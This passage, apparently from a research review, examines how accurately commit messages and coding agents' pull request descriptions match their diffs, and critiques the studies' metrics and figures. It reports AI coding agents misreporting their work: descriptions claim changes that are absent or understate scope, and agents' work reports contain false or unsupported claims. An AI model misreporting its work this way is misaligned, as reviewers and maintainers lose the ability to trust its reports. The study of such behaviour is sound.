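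The study is easy to misquote, partly because it gives the maximum share of bug fixes that are tangled as 15% in the abstract, 16% in the results and 20% in the conclusion. Other researchers have since cited it as showing that "at least 15%" are tangled, but the minimum in the data is lower.

To measure the harm tangled changes do, Herzig and Zeller wrote a program that separates them. It splits a commit into added and deleted method calls and definitions, then scores how closely each pair is related, for example by their distance in the file and whether they use the same variables. It groups the most closely related pieces together. When they tested the program on two atomic commits combined into one, it put about 80% of the pieces in the right group. The figure fell to 58% when they combined four.

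Herzig and Zeller then ran the program on the commits they had classified as tangled and recounted the bugs in each file. On average, the count changed for 16.6% of all source files. They describe these files as "incorrectly associated with bug reports", but the figure includes files whose count fell but did not reach zero. Only 1.5% to 7.1% of the files originally linked to a bug had none left. The ranking of files changed more, with 6% to 50% of those listed as most prone to defects dropping off the list. The program's own mistakes must account for some of these differences.

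A 2016 follow-up, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, found that the errors made little difference to models that predict only whether a file has any bugs, but that models that predict the number of bugs became more accurate after untangling.

### What bug-fixing commits contain

Herzig and Zeller judged whole commits, while Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) labelled them line by line in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*. Their data covered 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects, fixed in 3,498 commits that changed 289,904 lines. This was too much work for a small team, so they recruited other researchers and offered co-authorship to anyone who labelled at least 200 commits accurately enough and reviewed the paper. Four people labelled each line, and a label was accepted if at least three agreed.

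| Kind of change | All changed lines | Production code only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreement | 14.9% | 17.4% |

Production code here means Java files other than tests and examples, and refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Only a quarter of the changed lines fixed the bug. Most of the rest were tests and documentation, which aren't necessarily bad practice to include, since many projects ask for a test with each fix. Herbold and colleagues call tangling problematic if it harms a particular use of the data and benign if it doesn't. For predicting defects, they estimate that the share of bugs with problematic tangling ranges from 8%, if every disputed line was part of the fix,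 to 47%, if none was.

In production code, the labellers agreed that only 2.9% of commits contained an unrelated improvement and 7.8% a refactoring. But nearly 30% of commits contained lines they could not agree on, mostly because some saw part of the fix where others saw a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. There were many more such lines than careless labelling would explain. The rule that a commit should make one logical change is therefore hard to apply in borderline cases, even for experienced people looking at the diff.

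### True messages that cover part of the diff

Tangling matters to a reviewer because a commit's message may be true and still leave changes unexplained. Suppose Ana's message for the timeout and thumbnail changes describes only the timeout. A reviewer who checks each sentence of the message against the diff will find the new timeout and nothing that contradicts her. To discover the omission, the reviewer has to check each changed line for a sentence that explains it. This takes longer, especially in a large commit, and a reviewer who already trusts the message has little reason to do it.

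The omission also affects later readers. A colleague who wonders why thumbnails are 480 pixels wide will use Git to look up the commit that last changed the line that sets the width. She will find Ana's message about slow mobile connections and may conclude that the wider thumbnails have something to do with uploads, although Ana never wrote that.

Ana could solve the problem by splitting the commit or by adding a sentence about the thumbnails to the message. With the extra sentence, the commit would still be tangled and awkward to revert, but the message would cover the whole diff. The number of tangled commits therefore doesn't show how many messages are incomplete. Herzig and Zeller's count is an even less reliable guide, because they identified many tangled commits from their messages. Tangled commits were easier to recognise when the message mentioned the extra cleanup, and those whose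 messages omitted it probably ended up among the undecided. Tian and colleagues removed tangled commits before labelling, so their 44% excludes the messages most likely to leave out part of a diff.

### Which human rates are reliable

The rate of missing messages is reliable for a given set of projects, because empty messages are easy to identify. The estimate of how many messages in popular Java projects lack a "what" or a "why" is usable if it is quoted with the rule about links and obvious reasons. How often human authors leave part of the diff out of the message is unknown.

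There is also no reliable human rate of false messages to compare with the 1.7% of coding agents' pull requests that *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) classes as highly inconsistent. Tian and colleagues labelled whether a message contained a summary and a reason, not whether these were true. "Raise upload timeout because large videos fail" contains both, even if the diff lowers the timeout. The studies of tangling classified changes and did not test the accuracy of messages. To measure how often messages are false, researchers would have to check each statement against the diff, or against other records where the diff isn't enough.

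### What the authors' colleagues already knew

A repository contains only part of what a team knows about its code. If Ana and Tom spent the morning discussing failed uploads, Tom needs no more explanation than "Raise timeout to 60". A researcher would correctly label the message as lacking a "why", but would be wrong to infer that Tom didn't know the reason. The discussion may also be in an issue tracker, a chat channel or a mailing list that the message doesn't link to. Li, Faragó and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimization is Better than Generation* that some of the context developers use to write good messages is hard for software to retrieve.

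When a commit message omits the reason for a change, the omission may matter later. People who knew the reason may forget it or leave the project, and someone who joins three years later will have only the commit. The studies can't measure this effect because they count what messages contain and don't observe anyone trying to use them. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), a review of two decades of research, still lists as future work interviews and surveys of the people affected, and a thorough study of whether following the official guidelines is worth the effort.

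The evidence on tangling and on the "what" and "why" also comes largely from well-known open-source Java projects, where strangers have to work together and much of the discussion is public. Companies' private repositories may look quite different. The commits Tian and colleagues sampled end in February 2021, and those Herbold and colleagues labelled end in 2019. Updating this baseline will be difficult, because researchers studying a repository from 2026 would first have to work out which messages people had written themselves, and few authors record this, as the kernel's experience with its disclosure trailer showed.

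## What studies of coding agents' pull requests find

Coding agents usually deliver their work as pull requests, and many of these are public, so researchers can compare large numbers of descriptions with their diffs. Most of their studies use one dataset from 2025.

### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). This subset includes the commits, diffs, reviews and comments. It covers 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). AIDev also includes 6,618 pull requests by people for comparison.

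Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts. The other three agents use the account of the developer who launched them, so their pull requests in AIDev are identified by other signs, such as a branch name that starts with `codex/`. That developer can edit the description before anyone else reads it, so some descriptions in the dataset may be partly human work.

Codex opened 21,799 of the curated pull requests, about 65%. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), so an average over AIDev mostly describes Codex's first eleven weeks.

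Such averages can be misleading. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used a later release with 71,677 pull requests up to October 2025. Maintainers merged 55.6% of those with a "Co-Authored-By" trailer and 77.5% of those without. The gap comes from Codex, which rarely adds the trailer and has most of its pull requests merged. Among the other agents' pull requests, the merge rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for those with the trailer.

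The agents of mid-2025 are also out of date. Their makers have since replaced the models behind them, and GitHub announced in *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) that the renamed Copilot agent can now work on a branch without opening a pull request.

### How Gong and colleagues scored descriptions

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues studied how often agents' descriptions disagree with their diffs. They kept the curated pull requests that were closed, came from projects under either of two permissive licences, and belonged to the six most common task types. Codex had opened 72% of the remaining 23,247 pull requests.

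Nobody could read that many by hand, so the researchers gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 · scope + 0.4 · file type + 0.3 · task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file-type part measures whether the pull request changed the kinds of file its description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part measures whether the description's wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". Gong and colleagues classed a pull request as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61.

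Suppose an agent raises Ana's upload timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, and its description gives the new limit and the reason for it. With invented but plausible values for the three parts, the score is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.94

This is well above the threshold. Now suppose the description also promises a test for a 45-second upload, but the diff contains no test file. If the file-type part falls to zero and the others stay the same, the score is:

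0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54

The pull request is now below the threshold. A pull request that fails completely on file types is always flagged, because full marks on scope and task type bring it to only 0.60. If it fails completely on just scope or just task type, it can still score 0.70 and avoid a flag.

The score has a major limitation because no part of its formula compares the description's statements with the changed lines. If the agent had lowered the timeout to 15 seconds but written 60 in the description, the score would still be 0.94, because the length, the file and the vocabulary would be the same. The score can detect that a promised test is missing, but not that the description misstates an edit to the right file.

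### How far to trust the figure of 1.7%

The score flagged 406 of the 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. To check the flags, two of the researchers labelled 600 descriptions by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.892). They also used these labels to choose the threshold. Of the flagged descriptions, 74.2% were misaligned (precision), but the score flagged only 54.8% of all misaligned descriptions (recall).

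These rates and the results for two other methods the researchers tried fit a single set of counts. In the sample of 600, 42 descriptions were misaligned. The score found 23 of them, missed 19 and wrongly flagged 8 others.

The true rate is therefore probably higher than 1.7%. If precision and recall were the same in the full dataset as in the sample, about 2.4% of the descriptions would be misaligned. Another estimate is higher. Of the 569 descriptions in the sample that the score didn't flag, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. At that rate, the score would have missed more than 700 misaligned descriptions in the full dataset, and the total would be nearer 4.6%. Both estimates are rough, because the researchers balanced their sample by agent, task type and score, so it doesn't mirror the dataset, and because 19 is a small number to extrapolate from. The published confidence interval of 1.6% to 1.9%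 is much narrower than the range between these estimates because it doesn't account for the score's errors.

Gong and colleagues also used a strict definition of inconsistency. For this count, they treated partially aligned descriptions as aligned, so a description that covers most of a diff but omits the rest could count as consistent.

### Absent changes, omissions and placeholders

For a closer look at what goes wrong, Gong and colleagues labelled another 374 flagged pull requests. Together with the first 600 this gave them 432 that were partially or wholly misaligned, which they sorted by hand into eight types. A language model had drafted the list of types, and two people revised it. Three of them cover 86% of the cases:

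| Type | Share of the 432 | How Ana's agent might produce one |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed change is absent | 45.4% | It promises a test that the diff doesn't contain |
| Scope understated | 22.0% | It describes the timeout and omits the wider thumbnails |
| Placeholder or incomplete text | 18.8% | It leaves a template or a generic phrase in place |

These correspond fairly closely to false, incomplete and missing messages in human commits. The studies of people's commits lack counts of false and incomplete descriptions like the ones here, but these counts come from a selected group. Most of the 432 were included because the score had flagged them, and the score gives its largest weight to file types, so it finds promised but missing tests more easily than wrong numbers. The 45.4% is therefore weak evidence of how common absent changes are among all misleading descriptions.

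The mix of faults also varies by agent. Absent changes are the most common fault overall mainly because of Copilot, where they made up 74.0% of cases. Understated scope was the main fault for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%). Codex's cases were split almost evenly between understated scope (41.9%) and placeholders (39.8%).

### Copilot's unfinished drafts

Copilot opened 12% of the pull requests in the study and accounts for 58% of the flagged ones. The results for each agent, with mean hours to merge, are:

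| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted: flagged / others | Hours to merge: flagged / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% / 59.4% | 24.0 / 70.2 |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% / 73.3% | 28.9 / 23.1 |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% / 69.3% | 6.1 / 31.4 |
| Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% / 87.2% | 38.6 / 5.7 |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% / 58.3% | 14.4 / 21.8 |

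Maintainers accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests. The most likely explanation is that many of the rest were drafts the agent never finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". They also advise users to verify that agents commit their changes. This advice fits unfinished work better than finished changes with false descriptions.

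Copilot's workflow makes such drafts easy to produce. The agent opens a draft pull request as soon as it starts work, and until October 2025 it used the user's prompt as the first title, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). It adds a summary of its changes when it finishes, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025). A commit Copilot made in November 2025 to Flutter (2025), a toolkit for building apps, has the message "Initial plan" and changes no files.

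If a run fails or the user loses interest between those two points, a pull request remains with a title like "Add a test for large uploads" and an empty diff. The score would flag it, and a person labelling it could reasonably class it as an absent change. But the user typed the title as a request, and the agent never reported having done the work. In their later data, Yu and colleagues found a similar group, the roughly one-tenth of Copilot's pull requests that had no co-author trailer. Most of these were single-commit drafts, and maintainers merged only 13.2% of them.

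Descriptions could also go out of date. Copilot began revising the title and body while responding to reviewers' comments only on 30 July 2025, the last day of the curated data (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date*, 2025). Before then, if a reviewer asked for the thumbnails to go back to 320 pixels, Copilot could make the change but leave 480 in the description.

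An abandoned draft wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can recognize it by its empty diff. The 115 flagged pull requests that maintainers merged are more worrying, because later readers will rely on them. Copilot opened 8 of those. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, the score flagged 172 of 20,572, or 0.8%.

### Acceptance and time to merge

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others, so the acceptance rate for flagged pull requests was about 65% lower. Gong and colleagues' figure of "51.7% lower" is the difference in percentage points.

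Much of the gap comes from Copilot. Among the other four agents, maintainers merged 107 of 172 flagged pull requests (62%) and roughly 82% of the rest, so the gap shrinks to about 20 percentage points. Codex's gap is 25 points and statistically significant. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code could be due to chance, since those three agents have only 44 flagged pull requests in total.

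Gong and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of changed code. Low scores were still associated with lower acceptance. The regression didn't control for whether the agent had finished its work, although the amount of changed code is a partial proxy for that.

They suggest that poor descriptions undermine reviewers' trust. They may be right, but acceptance is a weak measure of trust. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that only 39.7% of agents' pull requests in the curated data drew a review or comment from any account other than their author, so many of the merged ones may have had no independent reader. A run that goes badly can also produce poor code and a poor description, and a maintainer who then rejects the code may never have noticed that the description didn't match it.

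The figures on delay are even weaker. Flagged pull requests took a mean of 55.8 hours to merge, against 16.0 for the rest, but this gap comes mostly from Codex. For Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, the flagged ones merged sooner, though those three results are based on 14 pull requests in total and prove little.

A few very slow merges also inflate the difference in merge times. The figures for individual agents cover 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that were merged, and their weighted mean is about 34 hours. For the overall mean to be 55.8 hours, the other three must have taken about five weeks each on average. Leaving out the slowest merges in the same way cuts the mean for unflagged pull requests to about 13 hours, so the difference remains but is about half as large.

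Gong and colleagues conclude that high inconsistency wastes "around 40 hours per PR". That figure counts the hours a pull request was open, whether or not anyone was working on it. Flagged pull requests drew fewer reviews on average (0.42, against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37, against 0.64).

### Similarity to what people write

Gong and colleagues scored no human pull requests, but two other entries in the same conference challenge used AIDev's human sample to compare agents with people.

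Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described single commits slightly better than people did, and whole pull requests slightly worse. For single commits, they used the CodeT5 model to generate a message from each diff, then measured how similar the original message was to the generated one. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. They also had GPT-4o grade the original messages against published criteria for good commit messages. The median grade was 4 out of 10 for agents and 2 for people.

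CodeT5 worked only from the diff, so a message that restates the diff will be closer to CodeT5's version than one that gives a reason from outside the code. Ana's two sentences about slow mobile connections, the most useful part of her message, would probably lower its similarity score. The agents may score higher on this measure only because they paraphrase diffs more closely. The GPT-4o grades don't have this problem, but Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that a language model may give higher grades to text written by language models.

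For whole pull requests, the researchers compared the description with the commit messages. People scored 0.88 and agents 0.86, which the researchers interpreted as a weakness of agents in summarising several commits. The effect was small, though, and the comparison does not use the diff. If an agent claims in both a commit message and the description that it added a test, the two texts will agree whether or not the test exists. A description that adds useful background to terse commit messages would score lower.

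Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs on all four measures. One measure, which counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, averaged 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people. Two others use models trained on code. With CodeBERT, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929, and with GraphCodeBERT, agents averaged 0.825 and people 0.782.

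This result covers only merged pull requests, which excludes nearly all of Copilot's abandoned drafts, so it is compatible with Gong and colleagues' high figure for that agent. Differences in style may also matter. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) finds that Copilot often puts blocks of code in its descriptions, and quoted code will share words with a diff whether or not the surrounding sentences are accurate.

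### Why similarity is weak evidence of truthfulness

Both comparisons rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers then compare two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. This helps find texts on the same topic, but it may miss false descriptions because they are usually on the right topic too. For example, a description that mentions a nonexistent test for uploads is still about uploads. Similarly, "Raise upload timeout to 60 seconds" and "Lower upload timeout to 60 seconds" differ by one word, and a typical embedding model will put them close together, although at most one can be true of a given diff.

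The scale is also hard to interpret. Half of the agents' CodeBERT scores lie between 0.914 and 0.961, but a reader can't conclude anything from these high scores without knowing how a description scores against a diff it wasn't written for.

Gong and colleagues tested an embedding model as a detector of misaligned descriptions, and it did badly. On their 600 labelled cases, it had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.150. Flagging every description would have scored 0.131. The model flagged about 400 of the 600 descriptions, including 33 of the 42 misaligned ones. It was a small general-purpose model, and another might do better. But if similarity can barely separate misaligned descriptions from good ones, a difference of 0.007 between two averages is no evidence that agents are more truthful than people.

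### A conflict over commit counts

Ogenrwot and Businge also report that people's pull requests contain more commits than agents' do, and call this the largest difference between the two groups. Their totals seem to contradict this finding. They list 440,295 commits for the agents' 24,014 pull requests, about 18 each, and 23,242 for the people's 5,081, fewer than 5 each.

The agents' total of 440,295 commits can't be right, because AIDev has only 88,576 commit records for the whole curated set, including unmerged pull requests. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, counted 86,315 commits in 33,580 of the same pull requests, or two to three each on average. AIDev also has 711,923 records of changes to individual files, and the 440,295 were probably records of this kind.

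The conclusion itself seems sound, because Pham and Ghaleb found a median of one commit for agents and two for people. The similarity scores are probably also unaffected, since they depend on the text of the diffs and not on how they were counted.

### Agents compared with people

The human and agent samples in AIDev are not well matched. The human pull requests come from repositories with at least 500 stars, and the agent pull requests from repositories with at least 100. The third and fourth most common tasks also differ: they are documentation and tests for agents, and maintenance chores and changes to build scripts for people. Either difference could account for a gap of a few hundredths in a similarity score.

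The best-matched comparison of agent and human pull requests is also the most recent, though it covers only changes meant to make software faster. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) collected pull requests up to June 2026. They applied the same star threshold to both groups, took 1,130 from each with equal numbers from every week, and removed human pull requests with visible signs of AI help. They recorded what evidence each pull request gave that the change worked.

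Agents reported some form of validation in 82.3% of cases and people in 80.6%. Agents relied less on benchmarks (timed test runs) than people did, at 46.1% against 57.2%, and more on arguments from the code. By the end of the period, though, they used benchmarks about as often as people did. In both groups, only about half of the pull requests with validation gave a figure for performance. By these measures, the agents of 2026 describe their evidence much as people do, with similar gaps.

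However, Peng and colleagues accepted statements that tests had been run, which a diff can't confirm. *VeeReview* (2026), which looks for signs of verification in agents' pull requests, warns that a fluent description does not show that any verification took place, and says reviewers should inspect the evidence the description cites.

Checks against fuller records find many more problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents gave to developers with the session transcripts, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. This figure can't replace the 1.7%, because these reports are a different kind of text from pull request descriptions and a single bad claim was enough for a report to be counted. But it is a reason not to treat the 1.7% as a measure of how honest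 agents' descriptions are.

On present evidence, agents' descriptions resemble their diffs about as closely as people's do, but no study here shows whether agents' or people's descriptions are more often accurate. Differences between agents are better established, although much of Copilot's difference may come from the way the product opens drafts. A fair test would use finished pull requests by agents and people from the same repositories and weeks. Reviewers who don't know the author would check every statement against the diff and look for changes that no statement covers, which none of the similarity measures can detect.

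## Experiments on writing, checking and reviewing change descriptions

Researchers who study repositories rarely know what an author knew when writing a description, or how closely anyone read it. In an experiment, they can control what a model or a person sees, plant errors, and count how many are found. They have run such experiments on models that write messages from diffs, models that check messages against diffs, and people who review changes.

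### Messages written from the diff alone

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, measured how often small language models write commit messages that don't fit the diff. They drew 268 diffs at random from CommitBench, a large collection of public commits, and had three models write a message for each. Two were general models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and the third was CCT5 (220 million), which specialises in code changes. All three had been fine-tuned on CommitBench messages. The share of messages that didn't fit the diff ranged from 14.2% for Qwen2.5 to 21.6% for the worst model.

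Two annotators judged the messages by working through a series of questions. A message passed if it meant the same as the developer's own. If it didn't, the annotators asked whether it conflicted with the diff, with the task or with itself. Most failed messages conflicted with the diff, as would a message for Ana's commit that announced a shorter timeout.

A message with an invented reason could easily avoid failing under these rules. Suppose a model writes "Raise upload timeout to allow for slow disks" and the reason is false. Nothing in the diff contradicts it, so the annotators would call the message plausible or mark it as unsure. The 14% to 22% therefore excludes most messages that describe the change correctly but invent its purpose.

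The labels are also less certain than those in the studies of human messages. Deciding whether a message is true seems to be much harder than deciding whether it contains a "what" and a "why". In a trial round on commit messages, the two annotators agreed only modestly (Cohen's kappa of 0.30). They reached 0.38 in a second round, after refining their guidelines, and 0.96 only after discussion. Tian and colleagues' raters, who only had to look for a "what" and a "why", agreed at 0.91 from independent readings.

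One published example shows the difficulty. The diff changes how Nomad, a program that schedules work across many computers, reads a recovery file. The new code keeps the old method for protocol versions below 3 and adds another for version 3 and above. CCT5 wrote "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". Liu and colleagues count this as a misreading because, they say, the change adds support for versions below 3. But the diff doesn't change how those versions are handled, and the developer's message also describes support for version 3. CCT5's message seems correct, except perhaps in calling an addition a fix.

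The three models were small even by the standards of their time. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. They also tried prompting models of about 70 billion parameters, but chose the small ones because the small models' messages shared more words with the developers' messages. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a message is true. The results are a reason for caution about using small models to write messages, but they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

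Liu and colleagues also tested automatic ways to detect the unfaithful messages. They scored each measure by how often it ranked an unfaithful message as more likely to be unfaithful than a faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best single measure, the similarity between the message and the code, scored 0.62. A combination of several measures, including the model's own confidence, scored 0.75.

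### The reason for a change

Even the best model has to guess Ana's reason for the change if it sees only her diff. It could write a fluent message that gives slow connections, large files or an overloaded server as the reason.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation*, tested this with a current model, Qwen3.6-Plus. They compared two existing methods of generating messages with their own system, TraceMsg, which drafts a message from the diff and then revises the stated reason in the light of an issue report. Three people rated each message in 120 cases on a scale from 1 to 5:

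| Method | What the model works from | Detail about the change | Explanation of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRaCMG | The diff and a similar past commit | 3.06 | 1.85 |
| ERICommiter | The diff and past examples, with guidance to give a reason | 2.42 | 3.09 |
| TraceMsg | The diff, then feedback based on an issue report | 4.13 | 3.71 |

A case from Apache Ignite, a database, shows the gap between the two columns. Records from the streaming system Kafka can arrive without a key, and a user asked for a way to derive one from the rest of the record, so the developers added a parameter for this. CoRaCMG's message described the parameter accurately and scored 5 for detail, but it scored 1 for the cause because it did not mention the missing keys. In another case, the developer wrote "Bumping version of javassist to latest" and the model wrote nearly the same message with the version numbers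 filled in. Neither message mentioned the memory leak described in the issue report.

Some of TraceMsg's advantage comes from the design of Zhou and colleagues' main test, which was to find the commit that fixed a given issue among hundreds or thousands of others. The right commit ranked first for 69.7% of issues when the reasons for commits were guessed from the diff, and for 89.3% after TraceMsg rewrote the reasons for the ten best candidates. But TraceMsg uses the issue to rewrite each reason and then matches the result against that same issue, so some of the improvement is circular.

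Because the rewritten reason depends on the issue, TraceMsg can give one commit different reasons when comparing it with different issues. They may all read well and fit the diff, and a reader who has only the commit can't tell which is true.

The choice of model made little difference. When Zhou and colleagues had other models write the first drafts for a sample of 251 issues, the right commit came first for 90.1% with GPT-5.2 and 88.5% with the much older DeepSeek-V3. The later revision could have hidden some differences between the drafts, but the result is still what one would expect if the models mainly lacked information. Zhou and colleagues rated how useful the messages were and did not count false statements, so their work provides no newer estimate to replace the 14% to 22%.

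An agent that made the change itself has more to draw on, because its session contains the user's request, any issue report it opened, the approaches it abandoned and the output of the tests it ran. If Ana tells an agent that uploads from phones are failing, the agent can repeat her reason without guessing. It can still make other mistakes, such as reporting a test that it planned but never ran. The false claims that Yang and colleagues found in agents' reports came from agents with full access to their own sessions. To measure the value of the extra information, researchers could have one model write two messages for each change, one from the diff and one from the whole session, and ask the person who requested the change to judge both.

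### Can a model catch a false message?

If models can reliably compare a message with a diff, a project could run this check on every commit. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* tests whether models can detect planted errors in commit messages. To create the errors, Claude Sonnet 4 altered the messages of 50,000 commits from Apache projects, each in one of seven ways. The same model then filtered the results, which left 32,160 original messages and 19,967 altered ones. A manual check of 700 altered messages found that 694 did conflict with the diff.

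Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) then judged whether each message matched its diff. Each model answered five times, and the majority counted. The table shows the average share of altered messages that the models caught with a plain prompt, worked out from the published results for each model:

| What the alteration changed | How it might look in Ana's project | Messages | Caught |
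|---|---|---|---|
| File path | The message names `network.py`, and the diff changes `settings.py` | 189 | 73% |
| Component | "Raise download timeout" | 5,242 | 69% |
| Extra change | The message also promises a test | 4,140 | 66% |
| Operation | "Remove upload timeout" | 6,856 | 66% |
| Missing change | The message omits the wider thumbnails | 176 | 64% |
| Function name | The message names a function that the diff doesn't touch | 381 | 61% |
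| Purpose | "Raise upload timeout to save memory" | 2,983 | 47% |

Five of the six models had the most trouble catching false purposes, with detection rates from 16% to 67%. A wrong purpose often doesn't contradict anything in the diff, as a wrong file name does. In one case from Apache Doris, a database, the diff removes a debugging aid that could make a function return zero. The purpose given in the altered message was to improve monitoring, but the real purpose was to fix a bug that the aid could cause. No model detected the mismatch under any of the prompts. The explanation from gpt-oss-20B was that removing the aid would make the reported value more accurate. That is a sensible reading of the diff, and a person without the original commit might well have agreed.

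The benchmark provides little evidence about omissions, which make up fewer than 1% of its altered messages but about a fifth of the misleading descriptions that Gong and colleagues classified.

### The headline figures and their labels

*CodeFuse-CommitEval* reports average recall of 85.95%, precision of 80.28% and specificity of 63.8%. It defines recall and precision for inconsistent messages, and specificity as the share of consistent messages that a model passes. On this reading, the models on average catch most inconsistent messages but also wrongly flag over a third of consistent ones.

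The benchmark's recall and specificity labels appear to be swapped. The benchmark also reports how often each model caught each kind of alteration. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average of these rates, weighted by the number of messages of each kind, is 73.05%. This should equal its recall, but 73.05% is listed as its specificity and 89.46% as its recall. The same is true of the other five models, to within rounding. The listed accuracies can also be reproduced only if the two labels are swapped. The program that computed the scores probably treated "consistent" as the positive class.

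With the labels corrected, the models caught 63.8% of the false messages and passed 85.95% of the sound ones. The 80.28% is the share of passed messages that were sound, and about 72% of the messages they flagged were false. These results reverse the benchmark's conclusion that models are better at recognising inconsistent commits than consistent ones. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, passed nearly every message and caught only 22% of the false ones, although the published discussion describes it as flagging too many messages.

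### How many alarms would be right in practice

In the benchmark, 38% of the messages are false. Real projects have far fewer, and this greatly reduces the share of alarms that are right. If b is the share of messages that are false, c the share of false messages that the checker catches, and f the share of sound messages that it flags by mistake, then:

share of alarms that are right = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

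At the 1.7% rate for agents' pull requests, 170 of 10,000 changes would have inconsistent messages. A checker with the models' average results would catch 63.8% of these, or about 108, but would also flag 14.05% of the 9,830 consistent messages, or about 1,381. About 7% of its 1,489 flags would be correct. With the labels as printed, it would catch 146 inconsistent messages and flag about 3,560 consistent ones, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

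Results depend on the model and the prompt:

| Checker | Caught, of 170 | Sound messages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, plain prompt | 108 | 1,381 | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, plain prompt | 136 | 1,068 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20B, shown two worked examples | 127 | 631 | 17% |
| Kimi K2, told to reason step by step | 157 | 2,206 | 7% |

gpt-oss-20B with two worked examples has the highest share of correct alarms of any combination in the benchmark. A checker that catches an average share of faulty messages could flag only about 1.1% of sound messages if half of its alarms are to be correct.

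These calculations assume that 1.7% is the true rate, which is probably too low. At 4.6%, the higher of the two estimates based on Gong and colleagues' sample, about 18% of the average checker's alarms would be right. The calculations also assume that the models would do as well on agents' descriptions as on the benchmark, which is doubtful. Most of the benchmark's messages and diffs are short (three quarters of the messages have fewer than 92 characters), and its creators kept an original message only if Claude Sonnet 4, working from the diff, wrote one with the same meaning. A message like Ana's, with a reason from outside the code, would often have failed this test, so the sound messages that remain are unusually easy to recognise as sound. Similarly, the creators kept an altered message only if a language model could tell it apart from the truth. A checker made from these six models would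 therefore probably do worse in a real project. A stronger model from 2026 might do much better, but the share of its alarms that were right would still depend on how rare bad descriptions are.

A checker whose alarms are usually wrong can still save work. In the example, false messages are four times as common among the flagged changes as in the whole set. If a person needs two minutes per change, checking the 1,489 flagged changes takes about 50 hours and finds 108 false messages. Checking all 10,000 would take more than 330 hours. But people may stop reading the alarms carefully after a dozen false ones.

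### Reviewing tangled and split changes

Kernel developers and many others ask authors to split unrelated changes, on the theory that reviewers will then find more faults. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 people (12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students). Everyone reviewed the same change, about 100 lines in seven files of a small arcade game. It added a new behaviour for one of the enemies and refactored all of them, and the researchers had planted three faults in it. Half of the participants received the change as one pull request, and the other half received the new behaviour and the refactoring as separate pull requests.

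| | One tangled pull request | Two separate ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
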